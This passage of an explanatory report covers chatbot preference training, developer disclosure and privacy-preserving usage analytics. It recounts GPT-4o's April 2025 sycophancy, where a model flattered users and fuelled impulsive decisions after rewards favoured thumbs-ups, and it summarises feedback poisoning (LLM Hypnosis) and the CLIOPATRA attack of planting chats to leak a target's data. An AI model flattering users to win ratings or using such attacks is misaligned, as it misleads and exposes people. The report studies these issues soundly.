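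Next, a model writes two or more answers to each prompt, and people hired as annotators compare them. OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, which saves effort because a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Anthropic's annotators chose between two answers in the middle of a chat, then continued the chat from the one they chose. Meta's annotators also recorded how much better the chosen answer was.

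The developer then discards some of the judgments. OpenAI dropped ties, and Anthropic dropped every comparison in which the annotator had only the weakest preference. This removes noise, but also evidence that many answers are about equally good.

The developer fits a reward model to the remaining judgments, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. If 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, A's score should exceed B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

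Finally, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula that this training approximates:

new probability = old probability × exp(β × score) / Z

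Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the original chatbot gives answers A and B equally often. If β is 1, the trained chatbot gives A 60% of the time, matching the share of annotators who preferred A. If β is 5, it gives A 88% of the time, and if β is 10, 98%. The 40% of annotators who preferred B would then almost never see it. Someone with the complete preference data could not predict how often the trained chatbot gives each answer without knowing β.

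Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, which Meta used for Llama 3 and Alibaba for Qwen 2, adjusts the chatbot itself so that preferred answers become more likely than rejected ones, using the same kind of data as a reward model would.

### Feedback from AI models and from users

Human judgments are expensive, so developers increasingly collect judgments from AI models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the method, describes UltraFeedback, a large open dataset of AI judgments, as a broader and cheaper source than human annotators. According to Chalkidis, models were generating most of the training data by the time of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

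An AI judge still needs standards, which it usually gets from written instructions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested how these instructions affect sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. The researchers selected 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour flattery, such as empathy and social harmony. For each value, they gave the judge two sets of instructions, one emphasising it and one suppressing it, and trained a small model on the resulting scores. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with the emphasised values wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often.

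The effect is small, and the researchers picked the values to produce it. Values chosen at random moved the results in both directions. Still, the effect means a developer who discloses only that "an AI model judged the answers" has left out something important.

Users also give feedback by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Their ratings are cheap to collect and cover questions people really asked. However, nobody gives users instructions, and those who click may differ from those who don't, as in the satisfaction survey that missed by 15 points. User feedback is also open to abuse. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments on small open models that one ordinary user's feedback can change a model's behaviour for everyone.

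### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, this behaviour had led OpenAI to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

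OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down data only as something OpenAI generally uses to teach its models.

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out on 2 May and was much more specific. OpenAI explained that it trains models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

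OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. The model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI sided with the users.

The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed. OpenAI's measurements in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data the new reward signal was based on. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will probably earn more of them in a trial, whether or not its answers have improved.

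Both accounts come from OpenAI, which describes the explanation in the second as an early assessment. That explanation is still unusually frank about how a feedback signal went wrong. But neither account identifies the primary signal or gives the weight of any signal, so outsiders can't check the explanation or work out how close other updates have come to the same result.

### How the weights decide which answer wins

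Suppose a user shows a chatbot a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two scores.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
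| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The honest answer scores well above the flattering one when expert judgments get a weight of 0.8 and user ratings get 0.2, but the flattering answer scores higher when the weights are equal. The switch happens when ratings get about 36% of the weight. In all four rows, a developer could truthfully disclose that it uses "expert judgments and user ratings", and readers could not tell which answer it was rewarding.

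The table also shows how changes that pass their tests separately can fail together, as OpenAI suspected had happened. If one team's change moves 0.1 of the weight from the main signal to ratings, honesty still scores higher than flattery. Adding a second team's identical change makes flattery score higher, which neither team would have seen by testing only its own change.

Weights can also mislead if the signals use different scales. If user ratings ran from 0 to 10, the honest answer would get a rating of 2 and the flattering one a 9. The flattering answer would then have the higher total, 2.28 to 1.20, even if user ratings had a weight of only 0.2 and the other signal had 0.8. Readers therefore need to know both each signal's weight and how widely its scores vary.

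### Whose preferences the data contain

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that whether people reward flattery when asked for their opinion depends on the dataset, so they may not always reward it as the GPT-4o case might suggest. They used an AI grader to measure how far each answer agreed with the user. They then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

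| Dataset | Who judged | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment (Meta) | Paid annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Users are often right, so a preference for agreement isn't always a problem. It is more worrying when the user is wrong. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was +23.4 points on Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answers.

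Community Alignment's annotators may not have had better judgment. Nearly 70% of their comparisons were between equally agreeable answers, so they had few chances to reward flattery. Without these ties, the annotators chose the more agreeable answer about 52% of the time, compared with 59% in each of the other datasets. The prompts also differed between datasets. The study comes from Meta, and three of its researchers had helped create Community Alignment.

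Datasets can contradict each other. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning on Chatbot Arena by 31 percentage points, after controlling for length. But HH-RLHF's annotators preferred refusals to answers that complied with violent or illegal requests. Developers often mix such datasets, so a reward model can be trained on conflicting preferences.

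To test how much a few of these votes matter, Movva and colleagues also reversed up to 1,000 Arena votes that had favoured unsafe answers over refusals, then trained a reward model on the changed data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would have given 25%), and its other abilities did not suffer. Arena's voters differ in milder ways too. According to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), they hardly favour polite answers, while the raters for two other datasets do.

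Reward models can also match some groups' opinions better than others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven open reward models to score every possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. It then converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the responses of 60 groups of people. Some models matched people better overall than others did, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education.

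This is surprising, since earlier research that Chalkidis cites found that chatbots trained on human feedback tended to reflect liberal, well-educated, high-income Americans. The method may be part of the explanation, because a reward model that gives every answer a similar score will appear to match whichever groups are most evenly divided, even if it doesn't lean towards their views. Elle's models are also old, as most of the data date from 2024. Still, the similar rankings suggest a shared bias that a developer could not remove just by switching from one of these models to another. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not reliably help either.

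Some preferences never get into the data because none of the answers annotators choose between express them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a religious answer and others a secular one. If the chatbot writes four secular answers, annotators' choices can't reveal this difference, however many annotators there are.

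Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, showing them answers written to express different values, and compared the results with the default answers of 21 AI models. In English, the range of values in the models' answers covered only 41% of people. When a model wrote a set of four answers, on average only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. Asking a single model to write four answers with "diverse values" raised this to 60%. An outsider therefore needs to know how the developer generated the answers as well as who judged them.

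### What developers have disclosed

Chalkidis looked for answers to ten questions in the public documents of six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

| Question | What Chalkidis found |
|---|---|
| What objectives should the model meet? | Helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness in all six families |
| Who chose them? | Apparently the developers, though half of the families have no clear statement |
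| Which objective comes first in a conflict? | Brief instructions in a few documents |
| How do annotators judge answers? | Mostly clear |
| Who are the annotators, and how do developers choose and train them? | Good detail for a few early models, little or none for recent ones |
| Where do the prompts come from? | Some early detail, but poorly documented overall |
| Which judgments do developers filter out? | Scattered details, often unclear whether they apply to preference data |
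| How many judgments are there? | About 160,000 comparisons for early Claude and 1.4 million for Llama 2, but few figures since |
| How do developers use them? | Clear in early documents, missing from the latest GPT and Claude ones |
| Are the data public? | Only Anthropic's early dataset, HH-RLHF |

The early documents show how useful such details can be. OpenAI disclosed that about 40 contractors judged answers for InstructGPT, that more than half were in Southeast Asia, and that three-quarters were under 35. It also published their guidelines, so readers could learn that OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished model. For GPT-4 and its successors, Chalkidis found no further information on who the annotators were.

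Even the early information leaves some basic facts unclear, such as the number of annotators. Chalkidis gives 30 to 40 for the early projects, while Zhang and colleagues count 115 for HH-RLHF alone.

Chalkidis graded every answer from 0, for no information, to 4, for information that meets the standards of open science. Only GPT, Claude and Llama got high grades, and only for early versions. Gemma's documents left six of the ten questions unanswered, although Google may have considered its Gemini documents sufficient for both. Chalkidis graded alone, so other readers might dispute individual marks, but the decline from published guidelines to no mention of annotators is hard to dispute. In August 2025, a few months after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's document on GPT-5 mentioned training the models to reduce sycophancy, but it did not explain whether or how OpenAI still used human judgments.

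Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the long reports that accompany its new models, give little space to training data and crowd workers. The sections on these two topics together take up less than a page in the cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and both start on page 12 in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That is enough space for a general description of the work, but hardly enough for the instructions, the choice of prompts, the filters and the weights.

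Competition is the most obvious reason for this secrecy, since good preference data are expensive to collect and a rival could train on them. Chalkidis suggests three more: developers now prefer to write about new capabilities such as reasoning, their feedback methods may have changed too little to seem worth describing, and AI models have taken over much of the judging. These are guesses about the developers' motives. Chalkidis also cites press reports that companies outsource much of the feedback work to poorer countries, a practice the developers' documents don't acknowledge.

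Companies have a good competitive reason to keep the data private, but a much weaker one to withhold basic facts about it. A rival would gain little from learning how many annotators a company hired or how often they disagreed. The exact weights are more sensitive because they are part of the training method.

### What to disclose and what to test

Meta's description of Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators, is an example of fuller disclosure. It gives the annotators' countries, their pay ($28 to $90 an hour), the checks on their work and how Meta generated the answers. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so anyone can measure how much they disagreed. But Community Alignment is a research dataset, and Chalkidis found only vague statements about the data behind Meta's Llama 4.

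For every source of feedback used in a released model, a developer should publish:

- who judged the answers, including how many people or accounts took part, their countries and languages, and any AI model that acted as a judge
- the instructions they received, including which objective comes first in a conflict
- where the prompts came from, which topics they covered, and how the developer generated the answers
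- how often two people disagreed about the same pair of answers
- what each filter removed, and how many judgments that was
- the weight of each signal, how widely its scores vary, and the most that any one user can contribute.

None of this requires naming an annotator. Of these items, disagreement is the hardest for outsiders to estimate. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that an independent reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the recorded choices in four open datasets. The mismatches could come from careless annotators, nearly identical answers or real differences of opinion. If only one person judged each pair, as in HH-RLHF, nobody can tell which.

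Tests of the reward model could replace some of these disclosures, especially the weights. Auditors could submit a thousand prompts, each with an honest and a flattering answer, and ask the developer for the total scores. In the business-plan example with equal weights, they would see that the flattering answer scores higher (0.75) than the honest one (0.60), and the developer could keep its formula secret.

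Testing can also uncover biases that don't come from the preference data. Developers usually build a reward model on top of an existing language model, and Christian and colleagues found that it inherits some of that model's values. In one example, the same developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama favored variations of "Freedom".

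Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models under identical conditions. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed early in training but never closed. Roughly 100,000 comparisons or more were needed to largely overcome the gap, and even that wasn't enough for models built on Alibaba's Qwen. One-word answers are far from ordinary conversations, so it is hard to know how much this matters to users. But a reader who had only a description of the preference data would have expected the two models to behave alike.

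If a developer has used direct preference optimisation, there is no separate reward model to test. Auditors could instead measure the probability of an answer before and after training, because the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities works as a reward score. They would need access to both versions of the chatbot.

Tests detect only the problems someone thought to look for. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI tested GPT-4o extensively but had no release test for sycophancy. A reward score also doesn't show how people disagreed. The gap of 0.41 between answers A and B would be the same whether every annotator slightly preferred A, or 60% always chose A and 40% always chose B. Only the developer's records can show which is true.

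## What can be revealed without exposing users

Many details outsiders need contain no information about users. Arena could publish how many variants a company tested, and OpenRouter could give the dates when it changed its methods, without affecting anyone's privacy. But other details come from private conversations or customers' bills, and even a total can reveal what is in them.

### How a total can expose a person or a customer

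Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) lists four harms to guard against: linking a named person to something they discussed with Claude, learning a sensitive fact about that person, learning a sensitive fact about a small group such as a local congregation, and exposing an organisation's private plans. Deleting names is not enough to prevent these harms.

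If a company reports that three people in a village of 100 asked its chatbot about bankruptcy, their neighbours may guess who they are. Linking records makes groups even smaller. Thousands of people may share a user's town, job or birth year, but perhaps only the user matches all three, and a social media profile may reveal their name.

Companies usually protect users by withholding small numbers, but readers can sometimes recover these by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, a group contains 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if Anthropic withholds the number for the "high" category, readers can work out that it contains the one remaining conversation.

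A large customer can be visible in a total that covers thousands of others. Suppose a model processes 10 billion tokens in a week, 6 billion of them for company A, 3.5 billion for company B and the rest for everyone else. Company B can subtract its own use from the published total and get 6.5 billion. If it knows that A is the only other big customer, it knows A's usage to within about 8%. If A moves to another model, anyone who follows the published total will see it fall by 60%.

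### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person, usually met by adding random noise. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Take two datasets, x and x′, that differ by one record. A procedure M satisfies the definition if, for every set of possible results E,

P(M(x) is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) is in E) + δ

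Here ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values stricter, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.5 and δ is zero, e^ε is about 1.65, so no result can be more than about 1.65 times as likely with your record as without it. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that you were in the data could become at most 62% sure.

Suppose a company wants to publish how many users asked about a certain illness, and each user adds at most one to the count. It can add noise to the count from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of a value z is proportional to exp(−|z|/b). Adding or removing one person changes the count by at most one, which changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most exp(1/b). To keep that factor within exp(0.5), b must be at least 2. When b is 2, the standard deviation of the noise is √2 × 2, or about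 2.8.

If the true count is 12, the added noise will put the published figure between 6 and 18 about 95% of the time, so a reader couldn't reliably tell whether the number had risen by half since last month. If the true count is 120,000, the same noise is about 0.002% of it. The noise doesn't grow with the count because it only has to hide one person.

Unlike most distortions of aggregate signals, this noise is harmless to disclose. The company can publish b, and readers can allow for it.

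Repeated releases weaken the protection, because the epsilons add up. A person who uses the chatbot every day could appear in all seven daily counts in a week. If each count has an epsilon of 0.5, the total is 3.5, and the factor of 1.65 becomes 33. A company that updates a figure daily therefore has to add more noise or accept weaker privacy. The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. In *Urania*, a record is one conversation, so someone with a hundred conversations gets much less protection than the stated epsilon suggests.

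### Why token totals are harder

One user can add millions of tokens to a total, so the noise has to be large enough to hide a contribution of that size. The company must first cap how much each user can contribute, because no fixed amount of noise would be enough without a cap. The noise needed is proportional to the cap.

Suppose 100,000 people use a million tokens each and one company uses 900 billion, for a true total of 1 trillion. With an epsilon of 0.5, the results are:

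| Cap per customer | Total after capping | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 billion | 2.8 million |
| 1 billion | 101 billion | 2.8 billion |
| 100 billion | 200 billion | 283 billion |
| 900 billion | 1 trillion | 2.5 trillion |

No cap gives a usable total. A low cap gives a precise figure that is about 90% too low, and a cap high enough to include all of the company's usage adds noise larger than the total token count. The guarantee is meant to prevent an accurate total here, because 90% of the total is one customer's usage and an accurate figure would reveal it.

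Totals with many contributors are much easier to publish without exposing users. If no customer supplied more than a billion of a model's 9 trillion tokens, the noise would be about 0.03% of the total. But choosing the cap requires knowing how usage is spread, which outsiders often don't know. For example, Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* notes that it is unknown how much of ChatGPT's token total comes from a small share of "power users".

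For a service like OpenRouter, the number of accounts that use each model would be easy to protect, because each account adds at most one to a model's count. Customer concentration would stop being informative if it were protected the same way. A broad band, such as "the largest customer supplied more than half", would be a reasonable compromise, since it usually risks exposing a business's commercial secret rather than a person's private life.

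### How Anthropic and OpenAI study conversations

Text is harder to protect than counts because a single sentence can identify someone. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail Anthropic's system for addressing this problem. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights.

Clio takes a random sample of chats and uses a small Claude model to answer a question about each one, such as what the user wanted. The answers must leave out names and other identifying details. Software then groups answers with similar meanings, and a larger Claude model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a two-sentence description. Clio drops groups with too few accounts or too few conversations. A final model removes any group whose description still contains private information.

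Tamkin and colleagues don't say how large a group has to be. They also keep the number of groups secret, because knowing it could help abusers work out how much they can do before Clio detects them as a group. For a related dataset, the Anthropic Economic Index, the minimums are 200 conversations per country and 100 per US state, according to notes copied on the data-sharing site Baselight.

To test accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. For artificial chats about harmful topics, the figure was 84%. Staff also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. To test privacy, Anthropic had an AI auditor rate the data at each stage for a sample of 5,000 conversations. The auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw chats, 1.5% of the summaries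 and none of the final descriptions.

These are good results, but the accuracy tests were about topics. Anthropic warns in its appendix that they don't apply to questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, and that Clio tends to describe minor problems in alarming terms, partly because it is instructed to favour clear descriptions of harm. Two runs on the same data will also produce different groups, so Anthropic advises against treating a group's size as a precise measurement.

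OpenAI's 2025 study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, started from fixed categories instead. The study used about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to the HBS AI Institute, one of whose associates co-wrote it. Software removed personal information, language models sorted the messages into the categories, and none of the researchers saw what users had written.

The study also linked usage to people's jobs and education, which could easily have identified them. The researchers did this in a "data clean room", a secure environment that runs only queries approved in advance. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that it returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. Approving queries matters as much as the minimum group size, because someone free to ask anything could request a total for 100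 people, then for the same 100 plus one more, and subtract to find the added person's data.

### What outsiders must take on trust

A reader of either study has to trust the company's sample, its exclusions, the labels its models assigned and its choice of what to publish. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told Guo, in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*.

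Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic ran the studies, reviewed the results, and gave the teams only descriptions and counts. The teams were free to publish unflattering findings. Stanford's team found, for example, that over half of the conversations involved people handing consequential work to Claude.

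Anthropic altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study and gave the researchers its reasons. The Oxford figure excludes one question, whose results Anthropic removed entirely because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude. Nobody could check this by reading the chats, because privacy rules protected users. Anthropic said these rules also made errors "hard to catch".

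The teams had tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. OpenAI also checked the classifiers in its study against WildChat, according to a catalogue entry by Empirical Economics of AI, so their accuracy on ordinary ChatGPT messages could differ.

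Minimum group sizes also hide rare events, since a single case of extreme misuse would never form a group large enough to be published. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the minimums and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. The version of Clio that produces public statistics is therefore less useful for finding rare harms.

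### Whether the filters protect users

Clio has no formal privacy guarantee. Its designers argue that several imperfect filters together protect users well enough. Researchers have tested this claim in two ways and got different results.

Anthropic gave a privacy lab at Imperial College London the results of the 2026 pilot and two weeks to identify someone. The lab couldn't identify any users, but it linked one group to a popular open-source project by its distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially in response.

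In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio. They mixed invented medical chats with real chats from WildChat, then planted chats of their own that steered the system into describing a target's conversation. An attacker who knew only the target's age, gender and one symptom could extract the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and was almost never wrong when the attack appeared to succeed. Clio's minimum group size didn't prevent this because the planted chats counted toward the minimum, and Clio's own auditor missed major leaks.

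Anthropic considers planted chats impractical because an outsider wouldn't know a study's question or dates in advance, and the chats would have to be picked at random from a huge volume of traffic. The target's conversation would have to be in the sample too, which an attacker can't arrange. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design beforehand. Anthropic's threat model covers planted chats and malicious researchers separately, but not together.

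The attack seems unlikely to work often against the real system, but it shows that the filters can fail together, which undermines the argument for layering them. Kairouz works at Google Research and has helped develop rival systems with formal guarantees, so he isn't neutral, but the experiment can be judged on its own merits.

### Summaries with a formal guarantee

*Urania* protects users by limiting what its description-writing model sees, rather than relying on the model to leave out private details. It groups conversations with a differentially private method, then selects up to five keywords from a preset list for each sampled conversation. It adds noise to the keyword counts and gives the model only the most common keywords. The model never sees a conversation, so it can't leak one, whatever it writes. The descriptions are less detailed as a result, since a handful of keywords can't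 convey much about what people were doing.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for recovering some of that detail. The system starts from the questions analysts want answered, sorts conversations into categories and subcategories, and publishes a table of artificial records with roughly the same statistics as the real ones. Analysts can then query the table as often as they like without further loss of privacy. On WildChat, the system's accuracy on questions with definite answers averaged 12.7 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method. It still works poorly on long conversations that keep changing topic.

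Google already uses a simpler system in its Recorder app for Pixel phones. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains that a language model sorts transcripts into topics such as reminders and business meetings, and software adds noise to the count for each topic. It reports an epsilon of 1 per user. The technical paper, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), says the system treats each upload as a separate record, so the guarantee applies per user only if each user contributes one upload. The data come only from people who turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone", and no mathematical proof can show whether they use the app like everyone else.

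### The missing half of Facebook's US users

Through a research group called Social Science One, Facebook gave academics a vast dataset on how people interacted with links on the site. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (September 2021) reported that the data covered only about half of Facebook's US users, leaving out those whose political leanings Facebook couldn't detect. Researchers had been using the data for about two years.

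Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021) reports that Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered that Facebook had given researchers incomplete data. He noticed because the data didn't match a report on widely viewed content that Facebook had published that August. Facebook blamed a technical error.

Privacy protection would not have revealed the problem. Differential privacy compares a dataset with and without one record, so a file that lacks half of its users can satisfy the definition as well as a complete one. The added noise may even make a gap harder to notice, because readers expect the figures to be slightly off.

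The omission changed results. In an addendum to their earlier study, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) found that fake news made up 10% of clicks in December 2018 in the flawed data and 7% in the corrected data. Facebook's mistake had made the site look worse than it was, which suggests that the omission wasn't a cover-up.

Facebook had disclosed that the dataset included only links that at least 100 users had shared publicly, and this rule distorted the figure even more. In a separate panel run by the research company Nielsen, fake news made up 2.5% of all clicks from Facebook. When Allen and colleagues kept only the panel's clicks on links in Facebook's dataset, the share rose to 7%. People are more likely to share fake stories publicly, so more of these stories passed the threshold. Minimum group sizes in studies of chatbots could cause similar distortions by removing topics that are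 spread over many small groups.

Because Facebook had disclosed the threshold, researchers could apply it to other data and measure its effect, which they couldn't do with an omission they didn't know about.

### Who can see what

Giglietto needed only two releases to compare. Finding other errors takes more access.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request non-public data to study risks to society. Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission Adopts Rules on Researcher Data Access under the DSA* (2025) explains that a national regulator assesses each application, sets the conditions and may require the researchers to work in a secure environment. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025, and there is little experience with them yet. In May 2026 regulators were still meeting platforms to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's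 *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The duty to share data applies only to very large online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated, so researchers cannot use Article 40 to get data from a chatbot or leaderboard outside that list.

| Who has access | What they see | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Totals, usually without small groups | Whether published figures agree with one another |
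| Researchers invited by a company | Answers to their own questions, after the company's review | Whether different questions lead to different conclusions |
| Vetted researchers under Article 40 | Non-public data that a regulator has approved | Risks that the company might not choose to study |
| Auditors | Raw records and the systems that produce them | Whether records are missing |

Auditors can look for gaps without publishing anything private. Facebook's research file was missing half of its US users. An auditor who compared the number of US users in the file with the number of active US accounts would have seen the gap, and could have reported only that the two numbers didn't match. The public would then have to trust the auditor instead of the company, which helps only if the auditor is independent.

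Researchers can also bypass companies by asking users for their data. The AI Observatory, which Reuel co-leads, combines seven datasets that people agreed to share. It has 24,521 conversations from about 5,000 users of 52 models, according to Guo. Researchers can check these conversations directly, which isn't possible with Clio's results. But the collection is much smaller than OpenAI's 1.1 million, and people who agree to share their chats may have tamer conversations.

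### Proving that a calculation was done as stated

Cryptography and special hardware can reduce how much outsiders have to trust a company's calculations.

The simplest tool is a commitment, in which the company runs its data file through a standard formula and publishes the short fingerprint that results. Changing even one record would produce a different fingerprint, so the company can't quietly alter the file later. It mixes in a secret random number first, because otherwise people could guess the contents and test each guess against the fingerprint.

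A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. For example, you could convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The friend puts the balls behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them to you again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, you would have less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. Being right that often convinces your friend that the colours differ, without revealing which ball is which colour. Arena could use similar logic, with much more mathematics, to prove that its scores follow from a committed file of votes without publishing the votes.

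Secure hardware does a similar job but relies less on mathematics and more on trust in the manufacturer. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. It also produces a signed statement identifying the program it is running. In Google's system, each phone encrypts its data and attaches a list of the programs allowed to process it. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, releases the decryption keys only to those programs. Google publishes the code, and a public log lets anyone check which versions it uses.

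Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that someone might learn about the data from side channels, such as how long a calculation takes, or might feed in fake inputs. Their approach also relies on the chip manufacturer not colluding with Google.

Google's guarantee also covers privacy, not accuracy. The list attached to the data fixes the program that adds the noise, but not the question the language model answers or the cap on each contribution, because the privacy guarantee holds whatever these are. An outsider can therefore verify that a chart of topics exposes nobody, but not that the model sorted the transcripts sensibly. To prove both, a company would also have to fix and publish the question, the model and the cap.

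Even then, the proof would apply only to the data it was given. If the company with the satisfaction survey deleted 100 negative ratings before publishing a fingerprint of its file, every later proof would be valid but would confirm the inflated figure of 86%. Facebook could also have proved its totals with half of its US users missing from the data.

Receipts would help detect deleted records. The company could give each user a code when they leave a rating, and let them check later that the committed file includes their rating. If a random 5% of raters checked, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one would find their rating missing. But receipts provide no information about the 9,200 users who never left a rating.

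## Whether disclosure makes signals easier to manipulate

Besides privacy, the usual argument for withholding details is that people who know what a measure rewards will change their behaviour to suit it. Fair Isaac, an American credit-scoring company, keeps its exact formula secret for this reason, and Google keeps changing its secret search formula, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) note in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*.

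The concern that disclosure makes signals easier to manipulate is based on Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Readers can't tell from either version how much information is lost, or whether secrecy would prevent the loss.

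### What economic models imply

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a decision-maker who sees a score for each person and wants to know the quality behind it, such as how relevant a website really is to a search. The decision-maker announces how much weight, β, the score will get. People then inflate their scores:

score = quality + m × β × gaming ability

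Here m measures how easy the score is to inflate. In the model, everyone knows the weight, gaming produces nothing useful, and some people are better at gaming than others. The last assumption matters most, because if everyone inflated their score by the same amount, the decision-maker could subtract it.

Suppose the weight starts at 1, which is correct as long as nobody games the score. Once people game it, the score predicts quality less well, and the new data support a lower weight. In Frankel and Kartik's example, a decision-maker who keeps updating settles at 0.7, because the data gathered under that weight also justify 0.7. They prove that a lower weight, say 0.6, would give more accurate decisions, because people would game the score less. But the decision-maker has to stick to 0.6 even when the new data seem to justify 0.75.

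If quality and gaming ability are unrelated, the average squared error is proportional to (1 − β)² + kβ⁴, where β is the weight placed on the score and k depends on how much gaming varies. A k of 0.87 produces the settling point of 0.7. On a scale where ignoring the score gives an error of 1, taking it at face value (a weight of 1) gives 0.87, a weight of 0.7 gives 0.30 and a weight of 0.6 gives 0.27. Most of the gain therefore comes from lowering the weight from 1 to 0.7.

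This is an argument for relying less on a signal, which works even when the rule is fully public. A company choosing a chatbot could treat leaderboard rank as one consideration among several. But one buyer can't reduce gaming much, and a buyer who ignores useful data loses out to competitors, so a market will tend to settle at 0.7.

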